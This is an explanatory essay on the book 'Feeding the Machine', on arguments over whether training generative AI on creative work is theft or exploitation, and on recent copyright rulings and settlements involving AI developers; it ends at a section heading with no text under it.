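# Mark Graham and "Feeding the Machine" on artists, writers and generative AI

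## What the book says about artists and writers

*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, is about the people whose work goes into artificial intelligence. The authors call AI an "extraction machine", a system that takes in labour, creative work and natural resources and turns them into products and profit. Most of the people they write about label images, moderate videos, keep data centres running or move parcels in warehouses. But they place writers, painters, musicians and actors in the same system, because AI companies also build their products from creative work, usually without paying for it.

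Canongate lists 18 July 2024 as the British publication date of *Feeding the Machine*, and Bloomsbury published the American edition that August. The German translation, *Feeding the Machine. Hinter den Kulissen der KI-Imperien* (2025), was nominated for Germany's business book prize.

### Graham, his co-authors and their method

Graham is professor of internet geography at the Oxford Internet Institute. According to the author note that the bookseller Abbey's prints with *Feeding the Machine*, he has followed the growth of a worldwide market in digital work since 2009, when the first submarine internet cables reached Kenya. He also founded and directs Fairwork, a research project that scores companies out of ten against principles for decent work. In *The hidden cost of AI*, a University of Oxford interview from July 2024, Graham said that Fairwork had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries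 and that many had improved conditions to raise their scores. He said he started the project because the way technology companies saw themselves was so far from what their workers experienced.

That background shows in the book. Graham thinks in terms of supply chains. He starts with the famous firm at the top, traces who does the work underneath, and holds the firm responsible for all of it. Muldoon and Cant both work on management at the University of Essex. Muldoon had already written *Platform Socialism*, and Cant had written *Riding for Deliveroo*. Cant also edits *Notes from Below*, a journal of writing by workers.

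The book draws on more than a decade of fieldwork. Antonio Dini, who interviewed Graham for an Italian quarterly in April 2026, counts over 200 interviews in seven countries, including Uganda, the Philippines and Iceland. Each main chapter opens with one person and then describes the industry around them. Muldoon and colleagues title these chapters by role: the annotator, the engineer, the technician, the artist, the operator, the investor, the organiser. The people they follow include Anita, who labels data in Uganda; Einar, who installs equipment in an Icelandic data centre; Alex, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Coventry; and an Irish voice actor, who represents artists.

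The book profiles no writers or painters, although its publicity specifically mentions writers. The chapter relies on one voice actor. Her story shows in useful detail how a creative worker can lose control of her work, but it can't show how common such losses are.

### How a model learns, and where copyright comes in

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from many examples, called its training data. During training, the model predicts what is missing from an example, such as the next word of a sentence or the clean version of a picture that developers have covered in random noise. A program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction more accurate. After a vast number of these corrections, the numbers capture general patterns, such as how dialogue runs or how light falls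 on a face. Speech models learn timbre and rhythm in a similar way. With enough recordings of one person, a model can produce a voice clone, which reads out sentences the person never spoke.

A trained model doesn't normally store copies of its training data, though it can memorise parts of particular works. Either way, training requires copying the works. Copyright is the legal right to control the copying of an original work for a set number of years. It usually belongs first to the person who made the work, who can sell it or sign it over. A licence is only permission to use the work on agreed terms, usually for payment. Courts are still deciding whether AI training requires a licence.

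A company that acquires the rights in the voice actor's recordings can generally sell those rights without consulting her, unless the contract or the law gives her a say. Copyright covers the recordings but not the sound of her voice itself, so it gives her very little protection once she has signed the recordings away.

### The extraction machine

*Feeding the Machine* begins its argument with what goes into AI, including physical work and materials. An annotator in rural Uganda earns the equivalent of $1.16 an hour for marking traffic lights and faces in pictures, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book. The materials include electricity, cooling water and the minerals in computer chips. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, highlights the book's forecast that data centres would use 27% of Ireland's electricity by 2028.

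Near its end, "Feeding the Machine" says that people power AI "physically with our labour" and also intellectually, because AI absorbs and recombines what humanity collectively knows. It then lists the human work that keeps the machine going, and includes making new paintings and literature in the same sentence as annotating datasets and repairing servers.

A small number of companies can turn all this into products because they own the expensive data centres, undersea cables and chips that large models need. "Feeding the Machine" calls this control "infrastructural power". According to the authors, the profit goes to technology shareholders and power gathers in "a narrow elite". Ethics Unwrapped notes that only one person portrayed in the book, the venture capital investor, escapes exploitation.

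"Feeding the Machine" places actors and warehouse workers in the same system, though the authors grant that the machine uses people differently depending on where they stand in the world economy. They argue that the machine needs what all these people supply but leaves them almost no say over how their contributions are used. These people also tend to be invisible. Graham told Dini that the biggest misunderstanding about AI is to see it as a self-sufficient technical achievement, when a huge amount of human work lies behind the interface. He was talking about annotation, moderation and testing, but the point also applies to novels used as training data.

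The comparison between annotators and novelists is imperfect. An annotator works for the AI industry, under a contractor who sets the task and pays by the hour, however badly. A novelist wrote for readers, and her book became training data years later without further work from her. Their bargaining positions are also weak for different reasons. Graham attributes low pay for data work to what he calls a planetary labour market, in which an employer can move the job from Kenya to India almost at once. That explains little about the novelist, whose position is more likely weak because any single book makes so little difference to a model trained on millions of them that a developer can do without hers.

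### The voice actor's contract

The book's most concrete material on creative work is its account of the Irish voice actor. Ethics Unwrapped and Dini both call her Laura, but she is Chloe in a 2024 interview.

According to Dini, Laura had worked for almost twenty years voicing advertisements, cartoons and video games and acting on stage. At some point she made recordings for a company under a contract whose small print gave up the rights to her voice "in perpetuity". Years later the company sold the recordings to an AI firm. Laura found out only after a cheap synthetic version of her voice had gone on the market, and she now competes with it for work. The jobs most at risk are the dull ones, such as reading out training materials. Katherine Seaton (2026), in *James Muldoon, Mark Graham, and Callum Cant*, a review for a Christian journal, describes such work as Laura's bread and butter.

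Reviewers differ over whether she consented. Seaton writes that the clones appeared without the actors' knowledge or permission. The Publishers Weekly reviewer uses the odd-looking phrase "legally used without her consent", and Dini calls what happened legal and impossible to undo. I think these accounts are consistent if we distinguish two kinds of consent.

Laura's signature on a contract gave the company a right, but it did not mean that she had agreed to a synthetic competitor or knew one was possible.

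Graham told Dini in April 2026 that people often accept such bargains under economic pressure, with very little information and for fairly small sums, while what they hand over may later prove to be worth an enormous amount. According to Dini, people whose data is already online have hardly any options.

The missed windfall can be defended as a normal part of selling rights outright, since the buyer pays a fixed fee and takes the risk, and most old recordings probably never earn another penny. But Laura also has to compete with the clone for work, and a fee agreed years earlier for some recordings is unlikely to have covered that. An actor who sells an advertisement for a flat fee and watches it run for ten years misses out on money, but the advertisement doesn't compete with her for later jobs.

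### Signed away, or simply copied

In a 2024 interview, Muldoon made the much broader claim that AI companies took books, songs and paintings to train their models, usually without paying or acknowledging the people who made them. In most of these cases there is no contract to examine. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on AI and the arts, says developers of image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion gathered training data by scraping the web, which means copying material automatically and in bulk, with no regard for licences. The paper compares this to enclosure, the historical fencing-off of common land. It also mentions that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, let artists opt out of training. With an opt-out, artists still have to find out and object.

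Like Laura, Stephen Fry, whose praise Canongate prints on its page for the book, ended up with a synthetic copy of his voice. At a festival in September 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, he played a clip of it narrating a historical documentary. He had not recorded any of the narration, and someone had built the voice from his readings of the seven Harry Potter books. Fry's account mentions no clause that signed his voice away, whereas such a clause is central to Laura's case.

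The cases all involve what can be called *appropriation*, the use of people's creative work to build a commercial model without their meaningful consent or fair payment, whether or not the use is lawful. By treating the cases together, the authors can make a point that a narrower book about copyright would miss. Requiring developers to get a licence would solve the problem of scraping, but Laura's recordings came with the rights attached, and she was no better off. A licensing rule protects only artists who still hold the rights and can afford to refuse a bad offer.

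Laura and a painter whose pictures a developer scraped need different remedies. The painter may want stronger copyright, but for Laura that might only have raised the price the company got for her recordings. She needed a limit on the rights a contract can transfer, or a right to be asked again when somebody invents a new use. Blame also falls on different parties, because the company that wrote her contract may have had nothing to do with AI when she signed it. Her story can't serve as evidence for Muldoon's claim about books and paintings, because nobody scraped anything from her. That claim needs evidence about how developers collected their data.

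### What happens to art

In Seaton's summary of the chapter, AI may never produce true "art", but artists who can't support themselves may not produce it either. Many performers pay for the work they care about with work that they don't much care about. A voice clone that is only good enough for a safety video can therefore still damage the theatre, by removing the income that kept an actor available for it. This argument would hold however good the machine's own art was, so it doesn't rely on the claim that AI can never make true art, which depends heavily on what one means by "art".

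*Feeding the Machine* also argues that AI would stop working without a constant supply of human labour, including new paintings and literature. If so, artists have leverage. That may be right over time for the industry as a whole, but it is plainly not right for Laura's clone, which goes on talking even if she never records another line.

The artist chapter is in tension with Graham's description of the project. He told Dini that public debate always concentrates on the jobs that will disappear, and that he and his co-authors wanted to look at jobs that exist now and are often not decent. The chapter has to do both. Laura has no job in the AI industry, unlike someone labelling images in Uganda, who has a bad one. But her recordings help to make an AI product, which then causes displacement, the loss of paid work to a generative model.

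### Five strategies, and how far they reach

The last full chapter, "Rewiring the machine", sets out five strategies, which Seaton lists: collective power for workers across borders and levels of the industry, consumer pressure on companies, regulation and global agreements, worker-led organisations, and change in the wider economic system.

Graham puts most emphasis on workers' power. In the University of Oxford interview, he said isolated efforts were unlikely to achieve lasting change, but acknowledged that data workers face serious obstacles because employers can move their jobs so easily. Cant likewise advises voice actors to organise. This makes sense for future contracts, since a single actor who objects to a clause about perpetual rights can lose the booking to someone who will sign, while a group that refuses together is harder to replace. Organising is less useful for recordings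 that a company already owns, because the actors have no work left to withhold.

Graham's model for consumer action is the campaigns against sweatshops, which made clothing brands answer for factories they didn't own. He concedes that the campaigns did not end sweatshops. He also thinks AI is harder to campaign about, because people can picture somebody sewing a shoe but not anybody behind a chatbot. Artists may have an advantage here, because readers know authors' names and people recognize a famous voice like Fry's.

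Graham thinks regulation has to come mainly from rich countries. If Kenya raises standards, the work moves to India, and if India raises them, to the Philippines, but few AI companies would give up selling in the European Union. He therefore welcomed the EU's plan to make companies responsible for conditions throughout their supply chains. By 2026 Fairwork had started a certification scheme for AI with that law in mind, and Graham was telling Dini that much corporate talk of ethical AI is theatre until it becomes enforceable standards on matters such as pay and secure contracts. He added that the EU's AI Act covers how AI systems affect their users but not the conditions of the workers behind those systems.

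These proposals are for people who have an employer somewhere in the supply chain. Laura narrowly fits if the company that recorded her counts as a supplier. A painter whose pictures were scraped into a dataset has no employer or working conditions to inspect, so supply-chain rules would do little for her unless they also covered where training data comes from. The remaining two strategies, worker-led organisations and a different economy, would change who owns the technology. They apply to artists in principle, but they are the furthest from being something artists could use this year.

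### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the reporting. Publishers Weekly praised the book's "finely observed profiles" and singled out the voice actor's story, which it said reads like a dystopian parable. Seaton found the book very readable and its message hard to hear. The Ethics Unwrapped reviewers admired the detail but suspected that many readers would find the book "a bit of an overwrought attack on the excesses of capitalism".

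Kirkus Reviews was more critical of *Feeding the Machine*. The reviewer thought the authors were too excited about what unions could do, and complained that many of their alarms "are not particular to AI", so that some sections wander. Laura's contract is a fair example, since performers were signing away rights on poor terms long before anyone could clone a voice. The authors would probably not mind this criticism much, because they argue throughout that the AI industry runs on old methods, and Seaton takes this to be the book's central premise. Still, the reviewer has a point about focus, because a reader who wants to know what AI has changed for artists has to separate voice cloning from a longer history of bad contracts.

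The media theorist Gary Hall raised the sharpest question in *Robot Review of Books #11 & #12*. He asked whether the decision to write so accessibly was neutral, and whether the authors were themselves "guilty of feeding the machine" rather than changing the social relations behind the industry. The question is slightly unfair to Graham, whose Fairwork scores have, by his account, got companies to treat workers better. It is harder to dismiss in the case of artists, because the book offers them sympathy and a good analysis of the problems with one contract, but nothing yet that works like a Fairwork score.

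## How other critics and defenders see AI training on creative work

Muldoon, Graham and Cant treat artists as workers in a supply chain. Most artists who object to AI training start from the simpler complaint that a company took work that belonged to them.

### Creative work as property

The illustrator and writer Molly Crabapple calls generative AI the greatest art heist in history. In a television interview quoted by Bonner (2026) in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, she said that an art heist usually involves a painting or two, whereas AI companies "stole billions and billions of images". The phrase dates from a 2023 open letter that Crabapple organised with the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting. The letter urged publishers to avoid AI illustrations because developers had harvested copyrighted pictures without telling the artists, asking their consent or paying them. Crabapple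 made the accusation again in an April 2026 Guardian essay, which Rivera Amin (2026) included in *Required Reading* for the art magazine Hyperallergic.

The author Anna Funder and the law professor Julia Powles make a fuller argument about books in *Tech companies are stealing our books, music and films for AI* (2025), a response to a proposal that Australia let developers mine text and data without permission. They say books are property. An author may spend a decade on one, then license it to a publisher and live on the royalties. AI companies say negotiating with every author would be inefficient, but Funder and Powles reply that a farming or mining business would also find it efficient to steal its land. They want any AI product sold in Australia to comply with copyright and with moral rights, which include an author's right to credit. They also want developers to delete stolen work and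 negotiate proper consent and payment.

Some of Funder and Powles's claims are too strong. They write that nobody will write books if companies can steal them immediately, but people wrote books long before copyright existed. More plausibly, fewer people could afford to spend a decade on one. They also compare training to copying a whole book and becoming its distributor, which is a poor comparison because a model normally can't supply the book to readers.

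Funder and Powles describe technology companies as imperialists plundering foreign lands. Graham and his co-authors would recognise this description, but the two groups would disagree about the remedy. Funder and Powles want the market in rights to work properly, with authors and publishers on the same side. Laura, the voice actor in *Feeding the Machine*, lost control of her voice in just such a market, to a company with a valid contract.

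### Goetze's argument that training steals labour

Bonner, who defends artists working with AI, replies to Crabapple that theft means depriving somebody of property, and that scraping a picture doesn't take it away from the painter. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, concedes the point and looks for another sense in which training could be theft.

Plagiarism doesn't quite fit, because image models seldom reproduce a picture outright. Imitating a style is a more serious grievance. Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, users found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their requests, and Rutkowski has reported less interest in his commissioned work since. But a defender could blame the users for that. Goetze settles on theft of labour, with an argument adapted from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke:

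1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. When they apply their labour to materials they have a right to use, they own what they make.
3. Artists apply their labour to language, stories, techniques and other materials that nobody owns, so they own the resulting works.
4. Taking what someone else owns without consent is theft, even if the taker adds labour too.
5. Developers took artists' works without consent and built models from them.

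So the developers are like a baker who steals a farmer's grain and has no right to the cake.

The argument is weakest where it moves from owning a work to controlling every use of it. A painter can stop someone from taking her picture but not from learning from it, and if unlicensed learning were theft, nearly every artist would be guilty of it. Goetze recognizes the problem and appeals to what artists expect when they share their work. They put pictures online knowing that other artists will learn from them, but until recently most didn't know that companies were collecting the same pictures to build models, so the companies needed to ask. Goetze compares this to social media, where people posted personal details for their friends and the platforms used those details to target advertising.

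The argument from broken expectations is persuasive for a picture posted in 2015, but less so for one posted now, because artists know about scraping. Artists' lack of alternatives could strengthen the argument for newer pictures. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, notes that Meta trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and that many artists can't leave those platforms without losing their audience. Artists who stay for that reason know about the training but have hardly agreed to it.

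Goetze also argues from fairness. Locke allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A person who borrows from other artists easily meets that condition, but an image generator draws on millions or billions of pictures and produces new ones so quickly that it stifles competition, while the gains go to companies that were already rich.

The loss of livelihoods to AI may well be unjust, even if nothing was stolen. Typesetters lost their trade to desktop publishing, though nobody had stolen anything from them. Goetze accepts that the unfairness would persist even if developers paid royalties. A company could license every picture in its dataset and still put illustrators out of work. The argument from expectations therefore supports a duty to ask permission, but the loss of livelihoods needs a separate remedy.

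Goetze shares the book's interest in labour and extraction, but distinguishes this kind of theft from exploitation as Karl Marx described it, in which an employer who owns the tools pays workers less than their work is worth. Artists own their tools and sell nothing to AI developers. *Feeding the Machine* treats the underpaid annotator and the unpaid painter as part of one system, which makes it easier to see who profits from both but harder to say what each is owed. The argument from Locke gives Laura weak support because she sold her recordings, but the argument from expectations fits her case fairly well, since she could not have expected them to become a competitor.

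### Why some critics reject the copyright fight

Parker and Goldenfein (2025), in *Labor not property*, an essay for the left-wing publisher Verso, quote Funder and Powles and say that artists are fighting the wrong battle. Their main example is the dispute between the big record labels and two music generators, Suno and Udio. They argue that these models learn general features of genres, such as how a pop song is structured or how country drumming differs from hip-hop drumming. In their view, a rock star who demands payment for that is in effect claiming to own part of rock music. Copyright has always left style and genre free for anyone to use, and Parker and Goldenfein point out that this allowed white musicians to make fortunes from gospel and blues. They fear that a right over training would now give the labels control of these shared styles.

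This is a little hasty, because a record label can charge for copying a recording without claiming to own its genre, just as a photographer can charge for a picture of the sea.

Parker and Goldenfein's argument about money is stronger. Universal, Sony and Warner control around 70% of the global music market, and nobody expects each musician to negotiate with AI companies alone. Somebody would also have to divide the fees. If the labels divided them by share of streams, Taylor Swift would get more than all jazz recordings combined, and the ten most-streamed artists would collect about 36% of the total.

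In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a December 2025 lecture based on his 2026 book, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argues that artists would lose any new right over AI training to the companies that buy their work. He compares granting such a right to giving a bullied child more lunch money. He observes that American copyright has grown steadily since 1976, and that media companies have become richer while the share of their income going to creative workers has fallen. This happened, he says, because artists sell to very few buyers, including five big publishers, four studios and three record labels. If lawmakers gave artists a right over training, those buyers would rewrite their standard contracts to demand it, then sell the training rights to AI companies and use the resulting models to employ fewer artists.

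Laura's case supports him, because a perpetual-rights clause like the one she signed would swallow a training right too.

Doctorow would rather campaign for sectoral bargaining, in which workers across an industry negotiate with all its employers at once. American screenwriters can do this, but the law has prevented most other American workers from doing so since the late 1940s. He also supports the US Copyright Office's view that purely AI-generated work can't be copyrighted, because a studio that wants to own its films then has to pay people to make them. Parker and Goldenfein propose a wage for artists that AI companies would partly fund and a public body would manage. One artist quoted in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) suggested something similar, a tax on anyone who uses AI art trained on an artist's work.

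Supporters of stronger copyright have a reasonable reply. Copyhype (2025), a legal blog that favours strong copyright, points out that nobody expects engineers, chip makers or power companies to supply AI developers for free, and asks why authors should. A right that many artists would sign away is still worth something to a self-published novelist or an illustrator who has kept her copyright. Lawmakers could also forbid artists from transferring it. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, a law journal article, proposes a separate "learnright" that would cover the use of copyright holders' work in training. Doctorow's objection would apply in full if creators could sell the learnright outright, but much less if they always kept it.

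Graham and his co-authors are closest to the critics who focus on labour, since they too put most of their hope in workers' collective power. But the wage Parker and Goldenfein propose would also go to painters without an employer, whom the book's proposals mostly miss. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues more broadly that copyright can't deal with harms such as growing inequality and threats to democracy, and that people too often assume unethical conduct must also be illegal.

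### Hype, consumers and workers

Doctorow doubts that AI art matters much to AI companies' finances. He says illustrators earn so little that replacing all of them would not noticeably offset the cost of training and running image generators. He thinks the pictures are advertising meant to persuade employers that AI can replace much better-paid people.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack the claims used to sell AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing label for an assortment of technologies, and chatbots as systems that produce plausible text that nobody means. They object to companies taking artists' work without consent, and to the idea that the output can replace a person with something to say. They fear that employers will believe the claims, cut writers' and illustrators' jobs and rates, and leave the remaining staff to correct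 the output. They urge people to refuse such products, ridicule the claims made for them and support workers who organise.

Muldoon, Graham and Cant would accept most of that. But Bender and Hanna start from what companies claim about a product, whereas *Feeding the Machine* starts from the people whose work went into it. Models have improved a great deal since the spring of 2025, which has weakened any criticism that depends on poor output but strengthened Laura's complaint, because a better clone takes more of her work. Doctorow is closer to the book's approach in Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, where he says that what a machine does matters less than whom it does it for and to.

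Muldoon, Graham and Cant also distinguish their account from that of Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how technology companies turn people's behaviour into predictions and sell them. Zuboff borrows Marx's image of capitalism as a vampire that feeds on labour, but says in a passage quoted by The Intercept (2019) that the new version "feeds on every aspect of every human's experience". Muldoon, Graham and Cant say that she focuses on consumers, while they focus on workers. Their account treats a novelist as someone whose skilled work a company now sells in another form, rather than as one more user whose data it has collected. The two accounts can be combined. Goetze takes from Zuboff the idea of a "conquest pattern", in which a powerful group seizes a resource, declares a right to it and profits at the expense of the people it came from, and applies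 it to artists.

### The case for training, and the comparison with human learning

Defenders of training say that a model, roughly like an art student, studies many pictures, picks up patterns and makes something new. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that anyone who can lawfully access information should be free to read, analyse and build on it. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and would gain from this rule. Still, Doctorow, a critic of the industry, agrees that a ban on scraping would also hurt search engines, archives and researchers.

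The digital rights writer Danny O'Brien, quoted by Willison (2022), argued that a 4.2-gigabyte image model can't be a heist of every artwork on the internet and is better understood as a summary of what people know about art. The arithmetic supports him. LAION-5B, a dataset that developers commonly use, lists nearly five billion captioned images. That leaves about one byte of the model for each image, and a single pixel of colour usually takes three. A model of that size can memorise some pictures but can't store most of them.

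Art has also always involved borrowing. James Joyce took the plan of *Ulysses* from Homer, and beginners learn by copying painters they admire. Defenders add that the tools let many more people make things. Doctorow describes a group of friends who use an image generator to illustrate their weekly Dungeons & Dragons game, mostly for laughs, which takes no commission away from an illustrator.

Some artists build their own models on terms the contributors have agreed to. The musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst released Holly+ in 2021, a model of Herndon's voice that other people can sing through. For *The Call*, a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London, they recorded fifteen British choirs to train new models, and tried out a trust through which the singers could jointly decide how others use the recordings. Their work suggests that artists don't have to choose between AI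 and consent, but it doesn't show that the same method could supply a general-purpose model, which needs vastly more material.

Critics answer the comparison with a student in several ways, most obviously by pointing to scale. A student learns slowly from a limited number of works and becomes one more competitor, while a model can learn from millions of artists and compete with all of them at once. Critics also object that a company can own a model, unlike a student, and charge for every picture it makes.

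Bozenhard adds that people can answer for what they take from others. We can praise Joyce for what he did with Homer, blame a plagiarist, or ask a painter why she borrowed a composition. A model can't give reasons or deserve blame, so Bozenhard thinks the law could restrict training without restricting human learning. But the developers who choose the training data are people, and they can answer for it. Bozenhard replies that responsibility might then be spread too widely to be useful, but this seems weak when one company has assembled the dataset. Bozenhard admits that nobody has yet worked out what legal right would follow. Scale and competition look like better grounds for treating models differently from people, because they don't depend on what a machine can think or mean.

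Both sides also claim to be protecting competition among AI companies. Perault warns that restricting access to public information would disadvantage startups and further concentrate the market. Copyhype answers that data is already expensive without licensing, citing the tens of millions of dollars Anthropic spent on scanning books, which a small company couldn't have matched.

*Feeding the Machine* is surprisingly close to O'Brien in seeing AI as a product of collective knowledge. O'Brien concludes that everyone should be able to use it, while the book is more concerned with who owns the means of making it. A model that anyone can download and run would satisfy O'Brien and meet part of the book's objection, but Laura and the painter would earn nothing from it.

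| Position | What the wrong is | Who is wronged | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feeding the Machine* | Companies extract work from people who have little say over its use | Workers throughout the supply chain, including artists | Collective power for workers, backed by regulation |
| Ownership | Companies take creative property without asking | Authors, artists and other rights holders | Consent, credit and payment |
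| Theft of labour | Developers break the expectations under which artists shared work, then crowd them out | Artists, especially the poorest | Permission before training, with enforceable rules |
| Labour, not property | A few powerful buyers keep most of what creative work earns | Creative workers | Sectoral bargaining or a publicly managed wage |
| Critique of hype | Companies oversell AI, and employers use it to cut jobs and pay | Workers and the public | Refusal, ridicule and support for organised workers |
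| Defence of training | New restrictions would fence off public knowledge | Learners, new companies and users of the tools | Freedom to train on lawfully accessible work |
| Training by agreement | Developers leave contributors out of decisions | People whose work or voices train models | Consent and shared control of the data |

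## Copyright disputes and what they can do for creators

By the time *Feeding the Machine* came out in July 2024, authors, illustrators, newspapers and a picture agency had sued AI developers. No American court had yet decided whether developers may train a generative model on copyrighted work without permission. Courts have since ruled in several of these disputes. So far authors have won one very large payment, for books a developer pirated, and almost nothing for the training itself.

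### Copying to train and copying in the output

A developer copies works when it assembles its training data, and the finished model may reproduce them in its answers to users. Courts treat these two kinds of copying separately.

Liang and Lu (2026) explain in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* that judges decide whether AI output infringes copyright by asking whether it is substantially similar to the protected parts of an existing work. It usually isn't, because copyright doesn't protect ideas or style. As an example, Liang and Lu print a passage by ChatGPT about a woman and a boy crossing a bridge. Readers of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* would recognise the style at once, but the passage doesn't appear in the book.

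American disputes about training turn on fair use, the rule that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors, case by case:

1. The purpose of the copying. It helps a defendant to have made something with a new purpose, and hurts to have made a commercial substitute.
2. The nature of the original. Novels and paintings get more protection than factual works.
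3. The amount copied, compared with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the original.

Developers copy whole works, but they can argue that training requires whole works. Much of the argument is therefore about the market.

### Two judges and the flooded market

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other, and both sided with the developer on training.

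In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use, because the company used them to build something that writes new text. The authors had not accused Claude of giving users copies of their books. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of millions of print books it had bought, often second-hand. But he refused to excuse the company for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep as a permanent library.

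In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria was much less comfortable with training. He thought it would often be unlawful because of market dilution, in which a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when none is a copy. He expected established authors to suffer less than newcomers, whom readers might never find among the machine-made books. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of such harm.

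Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. Chhabria is more realistic about the economics, but Alsup has a point about the law, since copyright has never protected a novelist from people who write different novels. Dilution would also be hard for a single author to prove, because the flood of competing books might be just as large if the developer had left hers out.

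The judges agreed that authors can't count lost fees for AI training as market harm, because doing so would assume they already had the right to charge those fees.

### The settlement, and "almost every book"

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, before lawyers' fees, and many authors have to share that with their publisher. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, which ruled out many self-published and foreign authors. A later case could cost far more, because American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, although Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, calls the settlement a new ceiling for the industry's exposure.

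The money compensates authors for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one used copy of a novel, scans it and trains on it owes the novelist nothing.

Muldoon was right that the copying was enormous, but the court record doesn't support his statement, in a 2024 interview, that training data includes almost every book ever written. Google estimated in 2010 that the world held about 130 million different books. Anthropic's seven million pirated books would be about 5% of that even if none were duplicates, and the company didn't train on everything it stored. Adding the millions of books it scanned would still leave the total far short. Other developers may hold more, and the coverage of popular books in English is probably much better than 5%.

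### American cases that remain open

Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a finding against the AI company ROSS Intelligence that its copying to build training data was not fair use. ROSS had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a rival search tool. According to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*, the judges had asked traditional questions about what ROSS copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original.

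The ruling leaves open the bigger question about generative AI, because the court distinguished that technology from ROSS's tool, which found existing legal decisions and wrote nothing new. A chatbot developer can say that its product does something quite different from a novel, but that is harder for a company whose music generator competes directly with the songs it learned from. This may be why the trade bodies for American record labels and music publishers backed Thomson Reuters.

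Authors and newspapers are still suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* that the music industry filed a brief in the case in November 2026 because its own lawsuits depend on the same question of fair use.

The main case for visual artists is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other illustrators filed in January 2023. In August 2024 a judge let their central copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that the image model itself contains copies of their work. The ruling allowed them to demand evidence from the companies but did not decide whether the training was fair use. Liang and Lu still listed the case as a current dispute in February 2026.

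Much of the artists' grievance is about style. Liang and Lu suggest a test that could cover style, under which an output infringes a work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. They picture each work as a point in space. In their simplest version, a model can produce anything that lies between the points in its training data. Removing a point surrounded by others doesn't change what the model can produce, but removing one at the edge makes some outputs impossible, and under the test those outputs infringe the removed work.

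This test protects unusual artists most. It offers everyone else less as the collection grows, because the share of outputs that depend on any one work falls towards zero unless people keep making works extremely unlike the rest. The test also considers each work separately, so an illustrator with two hundred pictures in a distinctive style could lose, because removing one still leaves the model 199 others to learn from.

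### London and Munich

European courts have disagreed over whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the trial that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and dropped its claims about both training and outputs. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Judge Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), she held that the model's internal numbers don't store Getty's pictures and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

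Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about old versions of the model. Smith let Getty appeal on the copyright point, which she called "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, but it can't settle every UK copyright question about AI, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Even if Getty wins, no British court will have ruled on training in Britain.

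A week after Smith's decision, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and in favor of GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple requests. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that both the model and its answers infringed copyright.

The same court went further in a 2026 case against the music generator Suno, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail but is still a copy. After discussing the American fair use test for thirty pages, it also found that Suno had infringed copyright by training its model in the United States. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to collect the songs.

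Both courts could be right about the facts of their cases, because models memorise some works and not others. They disagree about what legally counts as storage. The Munich approach helps songwriters who can make a model repeat their lyrics, but it does little for a painter whose pictures the model never reproduces.

An adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini assistant reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the judges, who may soon say more about AI outputs.

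### What Britain has decided

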